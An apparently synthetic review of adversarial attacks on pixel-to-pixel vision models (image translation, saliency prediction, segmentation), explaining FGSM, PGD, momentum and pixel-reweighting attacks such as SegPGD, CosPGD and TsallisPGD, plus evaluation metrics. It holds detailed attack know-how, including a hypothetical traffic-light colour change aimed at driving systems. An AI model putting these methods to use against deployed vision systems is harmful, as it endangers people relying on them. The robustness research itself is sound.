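# Adversarial attacks on pixel-to-pixel vision models: image translation and saliency prediction

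## What is a pixel-to-pixel model, and what does it mean to attack one?

A pixel-to-pixel model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a value or a label for every pixel in it. The output can be another image, such as a street photograph generated from a diagram of the street, or a heat map of where people will look. An image classifier, by contrast, returns a single label for the whole image, such as "washer" or "zebra".

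Someone who knows how either kind of network computes its output can often find a change to the input, too small for a person to notice, that makes the output badly wrong. Researchers first studied these changes, called adversarial perturbations, in classifiers, and the standard attacks come from that work. In *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories*, Che, Borji and colleagues (2019) applied these attacks to what they called pixel-to-pixel tasks, a group that included both image translation and saliency prediction.

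### Three tasks

Image translation turns an image from one visual domain into another. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs, such as a street photograph and a map that labels each pixel of the scene as road, car, tree and so on. With the same network design and training recipe, pix2pix also coloured black-and-white photos, turned day into night and learned to draw building fronts from just 400 training images. On street scenes it reached only 256×256 pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, pix2pixHD, which reached 2048×1024 by training one network at 1024×512 and then attaching a second that adds fine detail.

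Matched pairs are expensive, and for some translations they don't exist. Nobody has a photograph of a horse and another of the same animal, in the same pose, as a zebra. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, dealt with this in a system known as CycleGAN, which needs only a pile of horse photos and a separate pile of zebra photos. It trains two networks at once, $G$ from horses to zebras and $F$ from zebras back to horses, and penalises them when a round trip fails to return the starting image:

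$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

Without this term, $G$ could satisfy its training objective by turning each horse photo into a convincing but unrelated zebra photo.

Fixation prediction means predicting a continuous map of where people will look in an image. A fixation is a brief pause of the eye on one spot. To make the correct map for an image, experimenters record where a group of people look while viewing it freely for a few seconds, then pool the points and blur them into a smooth map. Laboratory eye trackers cost $30,000 to $80,000 in 2015, and most datasets had only a few hundred images. *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) replaced the tracker with a computer mouse. Viewers saw an image that was sharp only near the cursor, and moved the cursor to whatever they wanted to see. The resulting dataset covers 10,000 images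 with 60 viewers each, and many later models train on it.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *SALICON*, built a model that shares the dataset's name. They took a network already trained to recognise objects, removed its final classifying layers, ran it on the image at two sizes and retrained it to match human fixations. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016), in *DeepGaze II*, left the object-recognition network unchanged and trained only a small "readout" network on top of it. DeepGaze II captured 87% of the predictable pattern in where people look, beyond their general habit of looking at the centre, compared with 56% for its predecessor. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) still uses a version of DeepGaze as a comparison model for human eye movements.

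In salient object detection, the model outputs a mask that separates the most conspicuous object from the background. For a photo of a dog on a lawn, a fixation map will probably peak around the dog's face, while a salient object mask should cover the whole dog and stop sharply at its outline. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2019) define the task formally in *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era*. For a $W \times H$ image, the model assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and training compares the resulting map with a mask, usually hand-drawn, that contains only zeros and ones.

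Papers on both of the last two tasks call their outputs "saliency maps", but the phrase has a second meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. In work on explaining classifiers, a saliency map shows which pixels drove the classifier's decision, not where people would look. Attacks on that kind of map form a separate literature, and here "saliency" always refers to what draws a human eye.

### How a network returns a full-size picture

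A classifier's layers shrink the image step by step into a small grid of numbers that record what is present and only roughly where. A pixel-to-pixel model has to recover the lost spatial detail, usually with an encoder-decoder. The encoder shrinks the image, as a classifier does, to a narrow middle layer called the bottleneck. The decoder then enlarges the grid layer by layer until it matches the input's size. In SalGAN, the fixation model from Pan, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2017), the encoder is the object-recognition network VGG-16 without its last layers, and the decoder has the same layers in reverse order. Fine detail, such as the exact position of an edge, is hard to preserve through the bottleneck, so Isola and colleagues added skip connections, which copy each encoder layer's output directly to the decoder layer of matching size. To measure the gain, they ran a separate labelling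 network on the generated street photos and checked its labels against the maps that produced the photos. Per-pixel accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Some fixation models use a simpler design because heat maps are blurry anyway. The model from Huang and colleagues computes a 37×50 map for a 600×800 image and enlarges it to full size by interpolation.

A network trained only to minimise average pixel error tends to produce blurry images, because when several outputs are plausible it produces something like their average. A generative adversarial network (GAN) adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Blurry images are easy to identify as generated, so training pushes the generator towards sharp ones. In pix2pix the discriminator also receives the input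 image, so a realistic photo of the wrong street still counts as a failure, and the objective keeps a pixel-error term to preserve the overall layout. On the same labelling test, pixel error alone scored 0.42, the combination scored 0.66 and real photographs scored 0.80. Pan and colleagues used the same idea for saliency, with a discriminator that receives the photo together with either a human fixation map or a predicted one. The word "adversarial" in GAN refers only to this contest between two networks during training, not to an attacker.

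People use these models directly and as parts of larger systems. With pix2pixHD, a user can edit a street photo by replacing trees with buildings or repainting a car, and its developers also proposed using it to generate training images for other vision systems. Salient object detectors help software crop pictures, write captions and summarise video. Models that remove blur or noise often clean up the input to another system. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Image Destruction* that an attacker who corrupts the clean-up model can make a downstream classifier fail without touching the classifier. They also describe a processed image in which the attack has changed the colour of a traffic light, which could mislead a person as easily as a computer. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show why this literature discusses driving so often.

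### Budgets, access and goals

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model's output wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of why small changes are enough. A linear unit multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

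A 256×256 colour image holds 196,608 values, so shifting each one by 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale can move the sum by about 1.6 million times $m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they typically move the sum by only 3,500 times $m$. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of clean digits wrong and 99% of perturbed ones, although people could still read the perturbed digits easily. Deep networks aren't linear, but the paper argues that common designs behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, because near-linear behaviour makes them easier to train.

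The perturbation budget limits how large the change may be. It is usually measured with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Choi and colleagues allow 8 out of 255 in most of their experiments. Che and colleagues use an L1 budget, which limits the total change across the image, or equivalently the average change per pixel (mean L1). An L-infinity budget of 8 lets every value change by up to 8. A mean L1 budget of 8 would also let an attacker change a tenth of the values by 80 and leave the rest alone, which would be very visible. The same number in two papers therefore may not mean the same difficulty. Any such budget also only approximates what people notice, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, listed better notions of perceptual similarity as future work.

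Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, and often computes the perturbation on another model, called the source model, in the hope that it transfers to the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) demonstrated this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They perturbed a picture of a washing machine without access to the phone app they meant to fool, then printed clean and perturbed versions and pointed the phone at them. The app recognised the clean print but misclassified the perturbed ones.

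Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack aims only to move the output away from the correct one, while a targeted attack aims for an output the attacker has chosen. For a classifier $f$ with input $x$, true label $y$ and perturbed input $x^*$, the untargeted goal is $f(x^*) \neq y$ and the targeted goal is $f(x^*) = y^*$ for a chosen label $y^*$. The untargeted condition is useless for a pixel-to-pixel model because almost any change to the input alters some output pixel slightly. Choi and colleagues instead look for the perturbation that maximizes the distance between the clean and attacked outputs. For targeted attacks, Che and colleagues pick a second image, the guide, and push the model's output towards the correct output for the guide.

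### Four gradient attacks

Nearly all attacks on pixel-to-pixel models build on four methods designed for classifiers. Each uses a loss $J(x, y)$, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse, and its gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. For a classifier, $J$ is normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns little probability to the true label. An attacker targeting a pixel-to-pixel model replaces the cross-entropy with a distance between output images and can keep the same update rules.

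The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that spends the whole budget:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

For each pixel value, the sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative. If a red value in the image is 100, the budget is 8 and the gradient there is positive, FGSM sets the value to 108, regardless of the gradient's size.

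One big step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, which it usually doesn't. The iterated form (I-FGSM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \quad x_0 = x$$

The clip operation keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of its original and between 0 and 255. With $\alpha = 2$, the red value goes from 100 to 102 on the first step. If it later reaches 108 and the gradient is still positive, the step takes it to 110 and the clip returns it to 108. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and the iterated attacks fooled it more often with finer perturbations that left the picture intact.

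Projected gradient descent (PGD) is close to the same algorithm, and many papers use the two names loosely. In the version from Mądry and colleagues the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside that set. With an L-infinity budget the projection amounts to the clipping above. The practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget, so the red value might begin at 107, step to 109 and come back to 108. Random starts allow an attacker to run the attack many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. They took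 this as evidence that PGD gets about as much out of gradients as any method can. That is a conjecture backed by experiments on small image classifiers, and they say openly that a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist.

The momentum method (MIM, or MI-FGSM) addresses a different problem, which is transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that an iterated attack follows the quirks of its source model too closely and gets stuck in a solution that works on that model alone. Their method keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

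$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the running total carries over to the next step, and with $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing by the L1 norm puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. If $\alpha = 2$ and the earlier red value of 100 has a scaled gradient of $+0.004$ on the first step and $-0.001$ on the second, I-FGSM moves it to 102 and then back to 100. With momentum at $\mu = 1$, the running total after two steps is $+0.003$, still positive, so the value goes on to 104.

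Adding momentum made the perturbations transfer much better. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on one classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. FGSM fooled the source model on 72% of images and the target on 28%, while I-FGSM fooled them on 100% and 23%. The momentum version of I-FGSM still fooled the source on 100% of images and raised the target figure to 49%. Perturbations computed on the same source with this version fooled classifiers hardened by training on perturbed images only 8% to 15% of the time.

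## Why does an output for every pixel change the attack?

An attack on a classifier has to change one output, but an attack on a pixel-to-pixel model has to change tens of thousands with a single perturbation. This affects the attacker's goal, the choice of target, the starting point and how the gradients from the output pixels add up.

Most research on the problem comes from semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class label such as "road" or "dog". Segmentation has an output for every pixel, as image translation does, but each output is still a label that is right or wrong, as in classification. Salient object detection is close to segmentation with two classes, object and background, so findings about segmentation should apply to it more directly than to translation.

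### The goal

For a classifier with a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, the margin is the lead of the correct class $y$ over its nearest rival:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

An untargeted attack has succeeded once $m$ drops below zero, which means that the image has crossed one decision boundary. A segmentation model has a margin $m_i$ for each pixel $i$, and all the margins depend on the same perturbation $\delta$. The attacker wants as many of them as possible below zero:

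$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[m_i(x + \delta) < 0]$$

The count in this formula changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and attackers maximise a sum of smooth per-pixel losses instead. According to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), that sum covers 100,000 pixels or more per image. Some saliency models label whole segments of an image at a time, so their sums have fewer terms.

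The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues helps explain why a perturbation moves each output less when it must attack many at once. With one output, the attacker shifts each input value according to the sign of its weight, and every shift contributes. With two output pixels whose weights are unrelated but equal in size, the signs agree for about half of the input values, and a shift there damages both outputs. For the other half, a shift that damages one output repairs the other by the same amount. Each output therefore moves on average half as far as it would alone. With 100 unrelated outputs, the best compromise moves each about 8% as far. Real output pixels are strongly related, since neighbours usually share a label and much of the network's computation, so dense attacks are much easier than that figure suggests.

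Choi and colleagues attack a translation model by maximising the distance $d(f(x), f(x + \Delta))$ between its outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The model has no margins or decision boundary, so there is no step at which such an attack has succeeded. When the training images are unpaired, there is also no correct output to compare with, so the reference is the model's own clean output, even when that output is poor.

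### The target

An attacker targeting a classifier with 1,000 classes can choose from 999 wrong labels, and any of them is a sensible target. A salient object mask of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 values, each 0 or 1, so there are $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks. Nearly all of them look like random noise, and a model trained on masks of solid objects may be unable to produce them, however large the perturbation.

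Attackers therefore choose targets from a narrow range of plausible outputs. Che and colleagues take the target from a guide image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, shuffle the classes at random for each image, so every "dog" pixel might get the target "train" while the dog's outline stays the same. A uniform target also works. In one demonstration, Croce and colleagues turned an ordinary model's entire label map into "grass" or "sky" with a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255.

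A target close to the clean output is easy to reach, so the success rate of a targeted attack means little unless the attackers explain how they chose their targets.

### The starting point

An attack on a classifier or a segmentation model usually measures loss against the true labels. The model is never perfectly certain of those labels, so the gradient at the clean image is small at worst, and the attack can start there. An untargeted attack on a translation model typically measures squared distance from the model's own clean output:

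$$D(\delta) = \|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla D(\delta) = 2\,J^\top \big(f(x + \delta) - f(x)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value, taken at $x + \delta$. At the clean image, $\delta = 0$, so the bracket is zero and the gradient vanishes for every model and every image. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 3, then $D = 9\delta^2$ and the gradient is $18\delta$, which is 18 at $\delta = 1$ and 0 at $\delta = 0$.

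FGSM would therefore return the clean image unchanged, and so would I-FGSM, however many steps it took. Using the unsquared distance doesn't help, because its derivative at the clean image is zero divided by zero. PGD avoids the problem by starting from a random point near the clean image. Without a random start, the attack would fail and the model would wrongly appear perfectly robust.

After a small random start, $D$ is roughly $\|J\delta\|^2$ and its gradient is roughly $2J^\top J\delta$. Repeated steps then amplify the parts of the random noise that the output is most sensitive to. This resembles the power method for finding a matrix's dominant direction, but the match is inexact because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. A targeted attack doesn't need the random start, since the guide's output already differs from the clean one.

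### Pixels that compete

The least obvious difference is how the gradients of many pixels combine. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower one input value by a single step, and two output pixels depend on that value. Pixel A starts with a margin of −2, so the model already labels it wrongly. Pixel B starts with a margin of 0.5, so its label is still correct. Raising the input value adds 0.6 to A's margin and subtracts 0.6 from B's, and lowering it does the reverse.

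| | Start | Lower the input | Raise the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of A | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Margin of B | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Pixels wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summed cross-entropy | 2.60 | 2.96 | 2.36 |

Raising the input value is the better attack because it leaves both pixels wrong, but PGD on the summed cross-entropy lowers it. With two classes, the cross-entropy of a pixel with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which falls as the margin grows, at a rate of $1/(1 + e^m)$. That rate is 0.88 for A and 0.38 for B, so A outweighs B. The step therefore pushes A, which was already wrong, further into error and makes B more secure. PGD is still optimizing its loss correctly, because the total loss is higher after lowering the input than after raising it.

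If the attacker ignores pixels that are already wrong, only B's gradient remains, and the step reverses. A's margin rises slightly to −1.4, but its label is still wrong, and B's margin drops to −0.1.

The general form is a weighted sum. With two classes, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_x \sum_i L_i = -\sum_i w_i \nabla_x m_i$$

where $w_i$ is the rate at which pixel $i$'s loss rises as its margin falls. For any number of classes $K$, Croce and colleagues bound the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to a pixel's scores $u$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class:

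$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1 - p_y)^2 \;\leq\; \|\nabla_u L_{CE}\|_2^2 \;\leq\; (1 - p_y)^2 + (1 - p_y)$$

Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls towards zero. Confidently wrong pixels therefore have the most influence on the next step, while confidently correct ones, which the attacker most needs to change, have almost none. The imbalance gets worse as the attack succeeds, because each newly flipped pixel joins the heavily weighted group.

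Translation models have a similar problem. In a squared-distance loss, each output value's weight is twice the distance it has already moved, so a value that has moved by 40 counts twenty times as much as one that has moved by 2. The attack can therefore severely damage one patch of the picture and do little elsewhere. This isn't always a flaw, since an attacker may prefer a ruined patch to mild damage everywhere.

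### Attacks that reweight the pixels

Much of the work on dense attacks since 2017 has been on better rules for setting the weights. The most common measure of an attack's strength is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the human labels assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. mIoU is the average over all classes, and a lower mIoU after an attack means a stronger attack.

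**DAG.** The Dense Adversary Generation method of Xie and colleagues drops wrong pixels from the sum altogether. The attacker first picks a wrong label $l'_n$ for each pixel $n$ whose true label is $l_n$. At step $m$ the attacker finds the active set $\mathcal{T}_m$, the pixels that the model still labels correctly, and computes

$$r_m = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \left[\nabla f_{l'_n}(x_m, n) - \nabla f_{l_n}(x_m, n)\right]$$

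where $f_c(x, n)$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ at pixel $n$. The attacker scales $r_m$ so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, adds it to the image and repeats until the active set is empty or 200 steps have passed. Raw scores have no confidence factor, so every active pixel counts on the same terms. In the two-pixel example only B is active, one step flips it, and the attack is over.

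Xie and colleagues tested DAG on 736 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object plus background. On the FCN-VGG network, mIoU fell from 65.49% to 4.09% after an average of 54 steps. Fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels at the step limit. The perturbations were faint, and shuffling their rows and columns removed nearly all the effect. DAG sets no fixed budget, so the size of each perturbation depends on when the attack finishes. The experiments also did not attack background pixels, which left fewer outputs to change. Croce and colleagues later objected to this, arguing that a robustness test should cover every pixel.

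**SegPGD.** Once DAG drops a pixel, nothing keeps it wrong. A later step aimed at other pixels can turn it correct again, and the attack may go back and forth. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, kept the wrong pixels in the sum at a reduced weight that grows during the attack:

$$L = \frac{1 - \lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t - 1}{2T}$$

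Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda = 0$ and only correct pixels count, as in DAG. Near the end $\lambda$ approaches one half, so both groups get equal weight, as in ordinary PGD. Early steps therefore flip new pixels, and late steps keep the flipped ones from reverting. With the starting margins of the two-pixel example, the step points in the right direction while $\lambda$ is below 0.30, which is the first 60% of the run.

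*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) compared PGD and SegPGD on an undefended PSPNet, a standard segmentation network. After 100 steps, the network's mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 3.72% under PGD and 0.83% under SegPGD. PGD had barely improved since step 40, while SegPGD was still improving.

**CosPGD.** SegPGD treats a pixel as either right or wrong, so its weight jumps at the moment the label flips, however narrow the flip. Agnihotri and colleagues replaced the switch with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the model's output at a pixel and the correct answer:

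$$L = \sum_i \cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x)_i),\, y_i\big) \cdot L_i$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and $y_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 at the true class. The cosine is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. In the two-pixel example, the cosine is 0.13 for A and 0.86 for B. Multiplying the earlier weights by these values gives 0.12 and 0.32, so B now outweighs A and the step reverses direction. CosPGD also takes the gradient of the cosine, which pushes the step in the same direction here.

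Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an undefended DeepLabV3, another standard segmentation network, with a budget of about 8 out of 255. After 100 steps, its mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 7.01% under PGD, 2.15% under SegPGD and 0.005% under CosPGD. CosPGD had already reached 0.69% by step 10, and each of its steps takes about as long as a SegPGD step. CosPGD's advantage comes partly from small regions. In their sample pictures, PGD and SegPGD relabelled most of the image as one class but left the area where that class was correct unchanged, while CosPGD changed that area too.

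Computing a cosine doesn't require classing each pixel as right or wrong, so CosPGD extends to regression tasks, whose outputs are continuous numbers. Agnihotri and colleagues apply softmax to both the output and the reference before comparing them. For a targeted attack, they replace the cosine with one minus the cosine, so that pixels far from the target get more weight. They tested this on optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames, with a target of no motion anywhere. Against RAFT, a widely used flow network, on driving scenes, PGD and CosPGD were level after three steps, but after 40 steps PGD left the predicted motion 7.3 pixels from the target on average, compared with 4.8 for CosPGD.

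The results for untargeted attacks on regression are less impressive. On optical flow, CosPGD and PGD caused about the same average error, though PGD concentrated it in fewer pixels. On image deblurring, CosPGD clearly beat PGD against the recent network NAFNet, but only matched it against the baseline network from which NAFNet was developed. The formula may explain these results. If the softmax runs over a pixel's three colour values on a 0-to-1 scale, even pure red and pure blue have a cosine similarity of 0.69, and black and white have a similarity of exactly 1. The weights then hardly distinguish damaged pixels from intact ones. None of these experiments covers image translation.

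Croce and colleagues changed the loss. Their masked cross-entropy counts only correctly classified pixels, as DAG does, which brings back the risk of pixels flipping back and forth. They also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Its gradient shrinks to zero as $p_y$ does, so no mask is needed to phase out confidently wrong pixels. They attack each image three times, with the Jensen-Shannon loss, the masked loss and a version of the masked loss that gives rare classes more weight, and keep the most damaging result.

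In one test they attacked a PASCAL VOC model hardened by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. Each attack had a perturbation limit of 12 out of 255 and ran for 300 steps. The model labelled 56.6% of pixels correctly under CosPGD and 45.3% under SegPGD, but only 31.5% under the masked loss and 28.1% under the three attacks combined. SegPGD was therefore stronger than CosPGD in this test, the reverse of what Agnihotri and colleagues found.

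Relative to plain cross-entropy, all of these rules give confident, correct pixels at least as much weight as doubtful ones. EroSeg, introduced by Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, instead starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, which tend to lie along object boundaries. It raises the threshold at each step so that the damage spreads inwards. The reasoning is that segmentation networks use surrounding pixels to correct local mistakes, so an attack should target a region's edges before its middle. EroSeg also gives object pixels more weight than background.

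Song and colleagues found EroSeg stronger than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every step count they tried, and it reduced mIoU on PASCAL VOC to below 3% by step 10. However, Agnihotri and colleagues had reported 0.69% for CosPGD at the same step, with the same dataset and budget and a similar network, which makes the result less decisive. EroSeg's threshold rises above 0.99 by the fifth step, so for most of a run it differs from masked cross-entropy mainly in its extra weight on objects.

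**TsallisPGD.** The strongest recent result comes from Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, who make the choice of pixels adjustable. They use the Tsallis cross-entropy, a family of losses with one parameter $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1 - q}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p_y} = p_y^{\,1-q}\,\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial p_y}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For smaller $q$, the factor $p_y^{1-q}$ reduces the influence of pixels where the correct class has a low probability. A lower bound on the gradient's size peaks at $p_y = (1-q)/(2-q)$, so the attacker can move the peak by changing $q$. The peak is at a probability of 0.75 for $q = -2$ and 0.5 for $q = 0$, and it approaches zero as $q$ approaches 1. In the two-pixel example, $q = -2$ gives A a weight of 0.0015 and B a weight of 0.091.

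Matyasko and colleagues first tried fixed values of $q$ and found that the best one changed with the dataset, network, budget and metric. They therefore raise $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it first focuses on pixels the network classifies correctly and confidently, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. They chose this schedule from six candidates on held-out validation images and used it unchanged in the final test, which covered seven combinations of network, training method and dataset, each at three budgets, with 300 steps per attack.

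| Attack | Average rank, pixel accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best on pixel accuracy in 16 of the 21 settings, but it never beat masked cross-entropy by more than 2 percentage points. On one adversarially trained street-scene model, it was 1.4 points weaker. Combining attacks that used different fixed values of $q$ worked better than using any one fixed value, which suggests that different pixels are vulnerable to different weights and that no single schedule works on all of them.

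### Is it still the same optimisation?

A sceptic can fairly argue that these are not a new kind of attack, since only the loss has changed and designing a better loss is engineering. Like classifier attacks, every method above takes gradient steps to increase a loss while limiting the size of the perturbation. Xie and colleagues write classification as a special case of their problem, with one target instead of one per pixel.

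Changing the loss can affect an attack on a pixel-to-pixel model more than it could in a classifier. In a two-class classifier, the gradient is $-w\nabla_x m$, where $m$ is the margin and $w$ is a single positive weight. FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each entry, so the weight disappears, and any loss that always rises as the margin falls gives the same step. With many pixels, the gradient sums one such term per pixel, so the relative weights can change the step's direction. Croce and colleagues note that the Jensen-Shannon loss's vanishing gradient is useful for attacking a segmentation model but undesirable for training an image classifier, because a confidently wrong prediction would produce almost no gradient to correct it. They also tried their new losses for adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

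The optimiser also had to change. Croce and colleagues found that attacks on segmentation models sometimes got stuck whatever the loss, even though a larger perturbation budget eventually drove accuracy to zero, which showed that the gradients were still useful. They therefore run the first 30% of the steps at twice the allowed budget, the next 30% at one and a half times, and the rest at the allowed budget, projecting the perturbation back inside the smaller limit at each change. In nearly every comparison, this worked better than both a single long run and several restarts, the usual remedies for classifiers.

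Published results suggest that improving the optimiser and changing the loss lower accuracy by roughly the same amount. In the test by Croce and colleagues, the adversarially trained PASCAL VOC model kept 56.6% accuracy under CosPGD. Matyasko and colleagues attacked the same kind of model with the same budget and number of steps, but gave every attack the shrinking budget and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size when progress stalls. Accuracy under CosPGD then fell to 34.6%. Accuracy under masked cross-entropy, which Croce and colleagues had already run that way, stayed at 31.5%. The better optimiser therefore lowered accuracy under CosPGD by about 22 points, although other differences between the two papers may account for some of that. With the optimiser held fixed, switching from plain cross-entropy to TsallisPGD lowered accuracy from 53.1% to 30.7%, also about 22 points.

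## How is success measured when there is no label to flip?

Researchers usually score an attack on a classifier by its fooling rate, the share of test images on which the perturbation changes the predicted label. Image translation and saliency models output pixel values instead of a label. If any change in output counted as success, almost any perturbation would succeed, because some pixel values would shift slightly.

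A threshold partly solves the problem of having no label to flip. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) stop an untargeted attack once the attacked map is more than a set distance from the clean one, and a targeted attack once the map is close enough to the guide image's map. But the success rate then depends on the threshold, and the task doesn't determine what that threshold should be. As Agnihotri and colleagues note, regression tasks have no absolute measure of correctness. Most papers on pixel-to-pixel models therefore report how far the output moved, which depends on the score they use and the image they compare the output with.

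### Scores for pictures, heat maps and masks

Ten scores cover most of the literature.

| Score | What it computes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between two images | 0 (identical) to 65,025 on the 0–255 scale |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | MSE on a logarithmic scale, $10\log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, in decibels (dB) | 0 to infinity (identical) |
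| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Match in brightness, contrast and pattern, averaged over small windows | −1 to 1 (identical) |
| Correlation coefficient (CC) | Linear correlation between two maps | −1 to 1 (perfect) |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) | Information lost when the predicted map replaces the human one | 0 (identical) upwards |
| Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) | Average predicted value at the pixels people fixated, after rescaling the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | No fixed limits; 0 is chance |
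| Shuffled area under the curve (sAUC) | Probability that a pixel people fixated in this image outranks one they fixated in another image | 0 to 1; 0.5 is chance |
| Similarity (SIM) | Overlap of two maps that each sum to 1 | 0 to 1 (identical) |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average absolute difference between a predicted mask and the correct one | 0 (identical) to 1 |
| F-beta | Weighted combination of precision and recall for a mask | 0 to 1 (perfect) |

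The first three compare pictures, the next five compare fixation maps, and the last two compare salient object masks.

MSE and PSNR carry the same information, and neither depends on how the errors are arranged. SSIM does. For two matching windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

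where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Take a flat grey patch with value 128. Brightening every pixel by 8 and adding random speckle of plus or minus 8 both give an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. With the usual constants, SSIM is about 0.998 for the brightened patch and 0.48 for the speckled one.

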